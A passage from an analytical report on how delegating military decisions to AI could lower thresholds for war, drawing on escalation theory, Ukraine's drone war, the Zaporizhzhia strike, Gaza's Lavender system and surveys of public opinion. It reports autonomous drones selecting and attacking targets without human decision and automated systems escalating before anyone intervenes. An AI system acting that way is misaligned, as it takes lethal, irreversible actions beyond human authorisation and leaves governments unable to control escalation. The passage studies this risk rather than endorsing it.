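# How delegating military decisions to AI could lower the threshold for war: escalation in conflicts like the one in Ukraine

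## Thresholds for war, the escalation ladder and what delegation means

Delegating military decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting a machine make, or in practice determine, decisions that people used to make. Software now steers some drones through the last seconds of an attack, proposes targets to commanders and sifts the intelligence that reaches governments. Ukraine in particular uses many such systems in its war with Russia, which began with Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and was in its fifth year in December 2026.

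Governments have begun to ask whether delegating military decisions to AI makes war more likely. In September 2024, 61 states at a summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI supported a "Blueprint for Action" that lists "lowering threshold of conflict" among the risks. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, cite the phrase as a sign that states have started to consider how AI affects the decision to fight, as well as its use on the battlefield. A threshold for war is the point at which a state judges that using armed force, or widening its use, is worth the losses and the risk.

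### Three thresholds in one phrase

That definition covers more than one decision. A state crosses one threshold when it moves from peace or crisis to open fighting. It crosses another when it widens a war already under way, by using heavier weapons, hitting targets it had spared or carrying the fighting into another country. The use of nuclear weapons is a further threshold beyond both.

A technology can lower one of these thresholds and raise another. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg makes this point about drones in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), noting that researchers have mostly asked whether leaders send force more readily when no crew is at risk, and have paid far less attention to what happens after the forces arrive. A government might send a drone where it would never have sent a pilot, then do little when the other side shoots it down. Evidence that drones make intervention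 easier therefore doesn't show whether they make wars more likely to widen.

A firm nuclear threshold may go together with a low threshold for conventional war. If both sides expect nuclear war to be ruinous, one of them may feel free to use force just below the nuclear level, confident that the other will not dare to go higher. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, traces this "stability-instability paradox" to the strategist Glenn Snyder.

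### Kahn's ladder and Schelling's lines

The standard picture of how conflicts grow comes from the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, whose book *On Escalation* (2010) first appeared in 1965. Kahn imagined a ladder of 44 rungs. Near the bottom is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. At the top is "spasm war", in which a state fires its whole arsenal (The Harvard Crimson, 1965). Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups, with six thresholds between them. He compared the groups to the floors of a department store, each with its own range of options (Baloogan Campaign wiki, *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*).

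The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 influenced Kahn's escalation ladder. Prospect points out that in 1960 Kahn had written as though escalation would probably run out of control, and that the peaceful end of the crisis suggested leaders could manage a confrontation step by step. Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thought, and Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) repeats the warning against using it as a rigid template.

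Morgan and colleagues criticize the ladder metaphor on two grounds. Real escalation does not follow a single line. For example, nobody can say whether the first conventional bombing of a city ranks above or below the first gas attack on soldiers. A ladder suggests deliberate steps, but states do stumble into bigger wars. Morgan and colleagues prefer the image of a climber crossing a treacherous mountainside, with the worst war at the bottom. That image suits delegation better, because escalation caused by a machine's error is accidental. The ladder also has few rungs for conventional fighting, and more than half of its rungs involve nuclear weapons. A war fought for years with drones, artillery and missiles would occupy a short stretch of it.

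Kahn's contemporary Thomas Schelling, an economist, explained what separates one step from the next in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which is excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). Schelling treats a limited war as a kind of bargaining. The enemies cannot negotiate the limits in detail while they fight, so each shows by its conduct which limits it will keep. Such a limit holds only if both sides can recognise it without discussion. "No gas" worked in the Second World War, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. In the Korean War the United States did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China. Boundaries of that kind are only lines on a map, Schelling wrote, "but they are on everybody's map". A threshold in Schelling's sense is a visible line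 between more of the same activity and something new, and it exists because people believe in it and expect others to.

Delegation to software doesn't fit this scheme well. Autonomy comes in degrees, and the side under attack can seldom tell whether a pilot or a program steered the weapon. A state could hand over one decision after another without crossing a line its opponent would recognise.

A military can also send a signal it did not intend. In 1995, during NATO's bombing of Bosnian Serb forces, planners used cruise missiles for the first time in the campaign because the missiles suited the target. Morgan and colleagues report that Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders took this for a major escalation. A program that matches weapons to targets by effectiveness alone would make the same choice, and nobody on the staff might notice that the enemy could see it as a signal.

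Thresholds also erode over time. Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign caused a sensation in the First World War, but by the Second World War few people expected submarine warfare to be restricted. Schelling described the national borders of the United States and the Soviet Union as a threshold of the last resort. Ukraine now sends hundreds of drones a night across Russia's border. Russia's defence ministry said its forces shot down 918 of them over more than 20 regions and annexed Crimea in the night before 3 December 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine hits Russia with hundreds of drones* (2026). Perhaps Schelling's threshold only ever applied to attacks by the other superpower, not by a neighbour without nuclear weapons, or perhaps it eroded gradually.

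### How wars widen

Vertical escalation raises the intensity of a conflict by using new kinds of weapons or attacking new kinds of targets, as Germany did when it brought poison gas to the Western Front. Horizontal escalation spreads a conflict to new places or parties, as the United States did when it extended the Vietnam War into Cambodia. The two often overlap. For example, a first air raid on an enemy capital reaches both a new place and a new class of target.

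For the question of delegation it matters more how a state comes to cross a line. Morgan and colleagues distinguish three ways:

- In deliberate escalation a state knows that its act will raise the stakes and goes ahead. Germany did so in the First World War when it let its submarines sink merchant ships without restriction, hoping to strangle the British war economy.
- In inadvertent escalation the act is intentional but its effect on the other side is a surprise. United Nations forces drove deep into North Korea in 1950, and China, whose warnings had been too subtle, entered the war.
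- In accidental escalation nobody in charge intended the act at all. German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940, British aircraft raided Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the long bombing campaign against British cities.

Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but not a step whose danger the other side has failed to see. To prevent such a step, a state has to make its own limits clear. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, clear rules of engagement and trained crews. These measures can conflict, because forces kept ready to retaliate help deter deliberate escalation but also have more chances to make mistakes.

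Morgan and colleagues count escalation as accidental when troops act on purpose but against their leaders' wishes because nobody made those wishes clear to them. Similarly, a machine that follows its rules in a situation its commanders did not foresee may work perfectly and still do something that no government chose.

How much weight to give accidents is debatable. According to a commentary from the MIT Center for International Studies, incidents can escalate a crisis, but few wars in history have broken out without the authorisation of political leaders. The accidental bombing of London happened when the war was almost a year old. This record suggests that errors are more likely to widen a war than to start one, but it comes from a time when a person almost always decided whether to fire after an error.

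### What armies and governments can delegate

The smallest decision a person can delegate is whether to fire in a single attack and how to steer the weapon onto its target. Terminal guidance, in which onboard software flies the last stretch without a radio link, delegates the steering. A larger decision is which targets to attack across a battle. Software searches drone footage and other data for possible targets and ranks them, and people approve entries on a list they did not draw up. The largest decision is whether the state uses force at all.

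The usual terms for human control can apply at any of these levels. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after launch. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief about Ukraine's front line, puts most systems there in the first two groups. It also argues that approval can become a formality when software flags thousands of targets a week and tired analysts pass whatever it offers. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes it more likely that the machine in practice decides even with a person in the loop.

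More human control is not always safer. According to the same article, requiring a person to approve every interception during a mass drone raid can lead to more deaths than letting interceptors fire by themselves under fixed rules. The risk of escalation also depends heavily on where the machine shoots. An interceptor that destroys drones over its own country's cities gives an enemy little reason to retaliate, while a strike drone that picks its own target across a border may give it a strong one.

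Erskine and Miller describe two ways in which AI could enter the decision to go to war. One is automated self-defence, in which a system calculates and carries out a response that amounts to a resort to force. Their examples are rival states' autonomous aircraft or undersea vehicles whose reactions to each other escalate out of control, and automatic responses to cyber attacks. The other is decision support, in which software supplies forecasts or recommendations but people make the final choice.

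Delegating self-defence to a machine can in effect delegate the decision to go to war. The machine has authority over a single engagement, but in a tense peace that engagement may start a war, even if no government has decided to let software choose between war and peace.

Decision support is less visible, and Erskine and Miller think regulators have largely overlooked it because an advisory program does not look like a weapon. They call a more direct role for AI in decisions to go to war "imminent and inevitable", though they grant that their argument is partly speculative. Their evidence is solid for the early stages, where intelligence agencies use AI in analysis and contractors have reportedly tested tools that predict an adversary's attacks. These uses are still some way from a cabinet going to war on a program's advice. Erskine and Miller find broad agreement only on nuclear weapons,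 where the United States, Britain, France and others have promised that humans will keep making the decision.

### What makes a conflict of the Ukraine type

Two neighbouring states are at war in such a conflict, and five features shape how it can escalate.

One belligerent has nuclear weapons, so any increase in the war's intensity or scope carries some risk, however small, of nuclear use. Both sides have to guess where the other would draw the line.

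Outside states supply the weaker side, which gives the enemy a reason to strike supply lines beyond the battlefield but also gives the suppliers a way to restrain the fighting. PBS News' *Ukraine fires nearly 1,200 drones at Russia* (2026) reported that in November 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy complained about speed limits on Starshield, a US satellite communications service. He said the limits held Ukrainian drones to 161 kilometres an hour along the whole front, too slow to catch Russia's jet-powered drones.

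The fighting runs close to the borders of other states, including NATO members, which have agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Russian drones violated Romanian airspace at least 23 times between January and mid-August 2026, compared with 18 times from 2022 to the end of 2025, according to ABC News' *Russia's escalating strikes in Ukraine increasingly spilling into NATO, Romania says* (2026). Romania's defence ministry saw no sign of intent and linked the rise to Russian strikes on Ukrainian ports along the Danube. Even so, by July Romania had begun shooting down drones that entered its airspace, according to ABC News' *Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war after years of incursions* (2026).

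Russia and Ukraine both use drones in large numbers. Ukraine launched almost 1,200 in a single night in November 2026. At that scale, even rare faults become routine. If one drone in 200 went astray, about six would have done so that night. There are also too few people to check each target when so many drones are launched.

Finally, both sides jam radio and satellite signals heavily. Jamming cuts pilots off from their drones, which gives armies a reason to let drones make decisions themselves. It can also push a drone off course and into a neutral or allied country. One night in November, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia. NATO scrambled jets, and the authorities in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia briefly told people to take shelter (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange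 strikes*).

Estonia's experience shows how these features combine. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports the Estonian defence minister's count, which covers 12 days of 2026. Ukraine denied choosing routes through Estonia, and no evidence from the wreckage contradicts this. The drones may have strayed because of human or technical errors in setting their routes, and allied officials have blamed Russian jamming for stray Ukrainian drones in the region. On 19 May a Romanian aircraft destroyed one of the drones over Estonia, so two countries outside the war were involved in an incident that Russia may have caused by diverting the drone.

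In a conflict like this, delegation could move the thresholds by several routes, and not all of them lead towards more war:

- Machines reduce the human cost of using force, so a government may fight where it would otherwise have bargained.
- A state that loses a machine may see less reason to retaliate than one that loses a crew.
- Automatic systems may err, or react to one another, before anyone can step in.
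- Stray and autonomous weapons may leave a victim unsure which state attacked and whether anyone ordered it.
- Decision-support systems may tilt commanders and leaders towards force, or give them grounds to wait.
- Drones and automation may put nuclear forces at risk or shorten the time for decisions about them.

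## Which military decisions machines already take, and why more are handed over

The effect delegation can have on these thresholds depends on how much decision-making armies have handed to machines. In Ukraine in late 2026, software is used in nearly every stage of an attack, but a person still picks most of the targets. Russian and Ukrainian troops launch thousands of drones a day at each other, and Hunder reported in June that pilots still flew most of them (*Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, Reuters, 2026).

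Drones also cause most of the casualties. War Room (2025), an online journal of the US Army War College, put their share at roughly 70 to 80 per cent in October 2025. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. In the same year Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, or about one for every 200 built. The AI share has grown since, but nobody has published a reliable figure.

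### An attack step by step

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. A person or a machine has to detect an object, identify it, choose it over other targets, approve the attack, steer the weapon and strike.

Software does most of the detection. Cameras, drones and microphones along Ukraine's 1,200-kilometre front produce far more material than analysts can watch or hear. Avengers, a system run by Ukraine's defence ministry, scans video from drones and fixed cameras and marks military vehicles and weapons. The ministry has said it detects about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, or more than one a minute. Zvook detects threats by sound, and Griselda extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian messages. CSIS estimates that AI replaces 99 per cent of human labour in this kind of analysis. People still decide where to send the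 reconnaissance drones and what the findings mean.

Identification is harder, because it means telling a tank from a tractor and a Russian tank from a Ukrainian one. Some drones now do this on board. Recognition software once worked at about 300 metres; CSIS reports an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Developers train small models on small sets of images so that they run on cheap chips. The models can pick out some targets that decoys or camouflage would hide from a tired soldier, but only if developers keep supplying new images, because the enemy changes how it hides targets. An expert interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* mentioned cases in which software classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one, and described the human in the loop as a safety measure for that reason.

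People still choose among targets, with growing help from software. Ukraine's command systems already include AI tools, some of which help plan operations. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that the aim is a single system that recommends decisions at every level from the frontline unit to strategic command. A senior Ukrainian air defence commander said in April 2026 that Russia was increasingly using AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, which could make each raid much quicker to plan. This is an opponent's assessment, and Russian staffs have not described their methods.

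Officially, a human approves every attack. Ukraine's defence ministry, Tsvok, and the officers and manufacturers CSIS interviewed all say so. The principle has little legal backing. The expert in GZERO Media's interview described Ukraine's main statement on military AI as a white paper without legal force, which leaves companies free to develop autonomous weapons. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Gerald Mako, Small Wars Journal, 2026) goes further than the officials and states that Ukraine prohibits AI during the final stage of intercepting a target. That can't be an accurate description of practice, because the ministry openly tests and buys software for that stage.

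That software is called terminal guidance. Once a pilot has marked a target in the drone's nose camera picture, it keeps the target in the frame and corrects the course until impact. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes testing seven manufacturers' versions. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, find a moving light armoured vehicle, lock on from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

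The ministry also reported a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes since the start of the year. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from hundreds to thousands or from thousands to tens of thousands.

Terminal guidance seems to make drones much more accurate. CSIS puts the success rate of ordinary drone attacks at around 10 to 20 per cent and of attacks with autonomous navigation at around 70 to 80 per cent. At the higher rate, an army needs one or two drones for a target that used to take eight or nine. CSIS also describes the gain as three- to fourfold, which fits only if ordinary attacks succeed about 20 per cent of the time; at 10 per cent, the gain would be seven- or eightfold. The figures rest on interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, and Ukrainian forces accept a hit within a "reasonable radius". Even half the gain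 would explain why units want the guidance modules.

If jamming cuts the link after the pilot has marked the target, nobody can call the drone back. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover a kilometre, and in that time a bus can drive up beside an armoured vehicle. The attack therefore has a human in the loop when the pilot marks the target, but not after the link is lost. A gunner can't recall an artillery shell either. In both cases a person has chosen the particular target, whereas fully autonomous weapons select targets without a person.

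Programmers who write such software describe the same limit. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, one who works with Ukraine's National Guard called the current stage "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, assisted navigation and guidance on the final approach. Another said that both sides already had the means for more autonomy but did not use them widely.

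### Jamming, too few pilots and mass raids

Jamming has pushed both armies towards autonomy more than anything else. Defenders put jammers near whatever they most want to protect, so the radio link tends to fail just when the pilot needs it. A drone that can finish the attack on its own makes the jammer much less useful. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times, describes Ukrainian units that have begun to use such drones because they resist jamming.

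An army facing jamming can still have a person choose the target. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, so the pilot keeps control to the end, though the cable's length limits the drone's range. Terminal guidance also solves most of the problem, and a person still marks the target. The pressure from jamming to let a machine choose arises only when a drone must fly deep into a jammed area to look for something nobody has seen yet.

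The second pressure is a shortage of people. Russia's forces outnumber Ukraine's, and CSIS found that Ukrainian commanders broadly agree that machines should replace soldiers in direct combat. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until July 2026, argued in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* that the war would eventually lead to battles between autonomous drones. Pilots are scarce and, according to Kramer (2026) in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, have become prime targets.

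Terminal guidance eases the shortage of pilots by making drones easier to fly. Soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS, whereas piloting used to require long practice. But each drone still needs its own pilot for most of the flight. For one soldier to control twenty drones, the drones have to find targets themselves or coordinate as a swarm. CSIS found swarms only in small experiments.

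An army can also take soldiers off the battlefield without delegating any decisions to machines. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People steered all the machines remotely. Ground robots have since become routine. Zelenskyy said they supported more than 20,000 missions in three months of 2026, according to the news agency AP. A government that considers only the risk to its own soldiers would see the same benefit in remote control as in AI.

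The third pressure comes from mass raids. On the night before 1 June 2025 Russia launched 472 Shahed attack drones, according to Frontliner's *AI soldier*. If they had arrived evenly over six hours, Ukraine's air defences would have faced a new one every 46 seconds, but drones come in clusters. Ukraine increasingly meets them with small interceptor drones, which cost far less than air defence missiles. Octopus, a Ukrainian design that Britain agreed in 2025 to mass-produce, can hunt Shaheds at night, at low altitude and under jamming, and uses software for the final approach. Tsvok told AP that he expected much wider use of autonomous interceptors soon.

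Human approval could become the slowest part of such a defence. Tsvok told Hunder that AI systems might eventually work so fast that people would slow decisions down, and he asked how people would then keep up with the systems' proposals. The problem is most acute in air defence, where there are seconds to act. On the front line, a few minutes' delay means losing a chance to hit a truck. Even if an army lets only its interceptors fire by themselves, the software and chips developed for them can also be used in strike drones.

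### The "Terminator mode" test

The claim that drones killed people in a 2024 test with no human decision about the target comes from one man, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. New Scientist published his account on 10 June 2026. According to a note by the Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area.

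The test took place near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew to the area, switched to what the developers called "Terminator mode" and cut their communications link. They then used onboard software to find and attack targets. Kokhanovskyy said the operators had no video from the drones or connection to them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*.

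The evidence for the deaths is indirect. The autonomous drones sent back no pictures, so the team later flew piloted drones over the area and found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Investigators concluded that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers and destroyed the truck. That stretch of front was under constant attack, so artillery or other drones could have done the same, and SOFX reports no footage of the strikes that could rule this out.

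Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and officially Ukraine fields no system that selects and attacks targets without a person. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that he was building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors in which people would act only at the last step. But the account embarrasses his own government, which supports human control in talks at the United Nations, and the techniques were within reach in 2024. CSIS, whose data run to that year, concluded that real autonomy had not arrived on the battlefield, though it could easily have missed a single trial with ten drones.

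If the account is true, people still chose the area and the moment. The machines decided everything else, including whether a figure in the frame was a target. Nothing in Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the software could recognise a soldier who was surrendering or wounded.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone called a Molniya flew towards a petrol station there, hit a wall and exploded. That day RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine wounded. The death toll rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

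Seven weeks later, Kramer's report for The New York Times made public the claim that software had chosen the target. Drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told Kramer that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once there, it searched for an object it had been trained to recognise, most probably a propane tank, and steered towards it without a pilot. It never reached the object. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that it failed to manoeuvre around a building close to the station.

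Several findings support the claim, and they prove different things:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that flew together sent out no radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation. This makes a pilot with a radio link very unlikely, but a drone that simply flies to programmed coordinates would also be silent.
- The wreckage of the drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the US company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. The computer is powerful enough to recognise objects, but a drone could also use it only to find its way by comparing the ground with stored pictures.
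- The module was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts say they found both the terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object that the drone was to attack. This is the only finding that points directly to a machine choosing its target.

The last finding is the hardest for outsiders to check. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the remains of two other drones, and the photographers recorded the Nvidia modules in them. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. For that drone, readers have to rely on the Ukrainian forensic team, which belongs to one side in the war.

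Independent opinion still leans towards the Ukrainian account. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, and said the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July, and says Russia has tested these drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukrainian intelligence has also reported a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, but the chip's presence does not show whether a person or software picks the missile's targets.

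In Zaporizhzhia, people chose to attack a civilian petrol station and the software chose a tank within it, so the machine decided less than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. The three people died because the drone failed to steer around a wall, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall. The strike is therefore little evidence on whether a machine is worse than a person at telling civilians from soldiers. It does show a state using a city where people live and work to test weapons that choose their own final target, which matters more for escalation.

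### Other signs of full autonomy

A second Russian drone, the V2U, may leave more decisions to software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian technical analysis of captured V2Us, which found enough computing power to run recognition software but no parts for a link to an operator. The drones appear to select targets independently and to coordinate in groups using visual markings. Here too, the evidence that radio parts are missing is stronger than the evidence for how the drones behave, which rests on what Ukrainian observers saw from outside.

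Ukraine has tested comparable weapons. Fedorov told The New York Times in July 2026 that a drone able to choose targets without any radio connection had taken part in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. In the interview, reposted as *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, he added that Ukraine does not yet mass-produce the drone. Meduza notes that no deaths from these attacks have come to light. Fedorov's account is the strongest evidence that Ukraine too has let machines choose targets, because he is the former minister who ran the programme. It is hard to reconcile with the ministry's assurance that a human always makes the decision to strike.

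Both sides have almost certainly used weapons that pick their own targets, though in small numbers and largely as experiments. On the scale that decides battles, machines steer weapons to targets that people have chosen. A government can still plausibly deny an autonomous attack. According to Mako, a drone without a data link leaves no operator logs or video to contradict the denial.

### Target lists in Gaza and the Iran war

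Ukraine's experience is mostly with software built into weapons, while Israel's war in Gaza drew attention to separate software that lists possible targets for people to choose from. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that scored Palestinians in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

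An officer approved each name, but some officers spent only about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer working nonstop could review the whole list in less than nine days. According to the same sources, the army knew from sample checks that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify people as terrorists, and said that analysts used the system as a database and had to examine each target independently.

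AI also helped with targeting in the 2026 Iran war. According to Mako, the American method lets software detect, identify or rank targets, while a person makes the final decision to attack. The Pentagon's rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Mako criticises them for leaving unclear what counts as appropriate. The requirement sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of targets per officer, so a 20-second approval could satisfy it on paper.

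Formally, software proposes targets and a person approves them in Gaza, in the Iran war and in most Ukrainian attacks, but the kinds of targets differ. Avengers looks for armoured vehicles, which are military objects wherever they stand and which an analyst can confirm by looking at the picture. Lavender identified people by inference from data about their lives, and an officer could not check that inference within seconds by looking at a photograph. Human approval is therefore a much weaker check on Lavender's targets, even without automation bias. This suggests that the number of human approvals is a poor measure of how much a state has delegated when assessing the risk of escalation.

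### Zelenskyy's warning

In September 2026 Zelenskyy told the UN General Assembly that the present wars should end before armies deployed AI to make life-and-death decisions. According to a French report of the speech, *Volodymyr Zelensky a déclaré à l'ONU que la guerre en Ukraine*, he said that AI might begin to decide as early as the following year and that states had to slow the process down. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, for the US broadcaster NPR, Kakissis (2026) described this as a warning about AI leading battlefield decisions.

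Zelenskyy had reasons beyond the technology to name such an early date. The official account of the speech, the President of Ukraine's *Putin Is “Patient Zero”* (2026), emphasizes stopping Russia and forcing it to de-escalate, and a deadline adds urgency to that appeal. His own officials have given longer estimates. Tsvok expected a unified AI network to oversee the battlefield in three to five years. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thought it plausible that hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones would operate on one battlefield within the next few years.

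These forecasts concern different decisions. Zelenskyy's date has probably passed for choosing a target in a single attack, if the findings from Zaporizhzhia and Fedorov's account of Crimea are right. The 2027 date looks early for conducting a battle, because the systems in use still advise commanders. The network that Tsvok describes would also advise them, but faster and at every level of command.

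## Cheaper force and the decision to start a war

A government that sends a drone instead of a crewed aircraft risks losing a machine but not a pilot's life. This is true whether software or a remote pilot flies the drone, so critics of armed drones described the possible consequences years before drones could choose targets. Their argument rests on casualty aversion, the public's reluctance to see its own soldiers killed. Leaders who expect to lose votes when soldiers die have a reason to bargain or to stop a war that is going badly, and uncrewed weapons remove part of that reason.

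The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps call this a moral hazard, an insurance term for the carelessness of people who are protected from the consequences of their own risks. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) sets out Kaag and Kreps's reasoning. A president who uses drones can look strong on defence without losing soldiers, while politicians who refuse to use them risk losing office. Reliance on drones therefore grows, and eventually a leader may no longer need the public's consent to fight. The political scientists Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig expect that as drones make war safer for their owners, armies will buy more of them and make them more autonomous, which lowers inhibitions further.

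Some researchers doubt that the public is as averse to casualties as this argument assumes. Christopher Gelpi and colleagues found that Americans' support for a war depends more on whether they expect to win than on the number of dead. Charles Hyde regards casualty aversion as a myth, but found strong evidence that American politicians and senior officers believe in it, which may be enough to restrain them. Zach Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu accept the argument but welcome the result, because they think states would intervene more often to stop massacres if their own soldiers were safe. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun expect drones to make small wars more likely and large ones less likely.

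### What surveys show about public support

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, states that studies suggest countries start conflicts more readily when they can rely on autonomous systems. However, most of the experimental evidence covers only what individual Americans say about remotely piloted drones.

Walsh and Schulzke recruited more than 3,000 Americans in early 2015 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of 12 versions, assigned at random, of a mock news story about a planned US attack in Yemen. The versions differed in the force used (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and the aim (fighting terrorists, stopping mass killings, restraining a hostile state or protecting a government from overthrow). About 300 people read each version. The drone stories stated that no American personnel would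 be at risk.

Respondents supported using drones more than ground troops for all four aims, and more than piloted aircraft for every aim except stopping mass killings. The differences were small. On a four-point scale, the average answer was just below "somewhat approve" for drones and slightly closer to "somewhat disapprove" for the other options. Walsh and Schulzke compare the effect to the consistent but modest difference in support between men and women. They conclude that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war but would not make an unpopular war popular.

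Even that modest effect may be an overestimate. People who learn that a government has chosen drones may infer something about the conflict itself, for example that the ground is especially dangerous. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three experiments in which participants were led to believe that the weather had decided between drones and ground troops. Support for the attack was the same whether it used drones or troops.

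*U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, presents a survey of a representative sample of 2,148 American adults. It was published by the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. Respondents chose between crewed aircraft, drones, either or no strike at all. When the enemy had strong air defences, 58 per cent chose drones, compared with 23 per cent when it had none. The share who wanted no strike hardly changed, so the danger to crews affected the choice of aircraft much more than the choice to attack. Respondents also rejected strikes on targets of little value, whichever aircraft would carry them out. Schneider and Macdonald estimate that a preference for drones may raise approval of air strikes by only 10 to 15 per cent.

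Support for drone strikes can also fall sharply depending on how the question is worded. In a polling experiment that Kreps described in Good Authority, about 52 per cent of Americans approved of the strikes when the question did not mention civilians or doubts about who the targets were. When it did, support fell to between 27 and 29 per cent. The experiment did not compare drones with crewed aircraft, but it suggests that foreign deaths can restrain a democracy even when its own soldiers are safe.

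Most of these scenarios involve terrorists or weak states. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* covers one closer to a dispute between neighbours. Respondents were asked to imagine that their country was in a territorial dispute and that its military wanted to send aircraft into the disputed area, with a 50 per cent chance of losing them. The 259 Americans surveyed read about either drones or crewed aircraft. Almost 52 per cent approved of sending drones, and about ten percentage points fewer approved of sending crewed aircraft. Only about 130 people read each version, so chance may explain part of the gap, but approval was also higher for drones among 656 security experts and 263 Indians, by smaller margins. The question was about an incursion, which is a much smaller step than a war.

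The effect seems to disappear among Russians, whose opinion matters more for a conflict like the one in Ukraine. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention. Moral arguments influenced them most. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that experiments on autonomous weapons rely almost entirely on American respondents and often use terrorist targets, which may inflate approval.

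Unmanned strikes rose from around 50 under President George W. Bush to more than 500 under Barack Obama, according to Macdonald and Schneider's article *How Will Trump Wage War?* in Political Violence at Glance. They attribute the rise partly to Obama's aversion to risk, which led him to prefer drones, whereas Bush was more willing to send crews. If so, drones may lead cautious leaders to use force they would otherwise have avoided, or they may only replace crewed strikes those leaders would have ordered anyway. The totals don't show which happened, and Obama also had more drones to use.

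Walsh and Schulzke expected greater autonomy to add little to these effects because remote pilots are already out of danger. That is true of American pilots thousands of kilometres away, but pilots near the front in Ukraine are at risk, and replacing them with software can save lives.

### A bargaining model of cheap war

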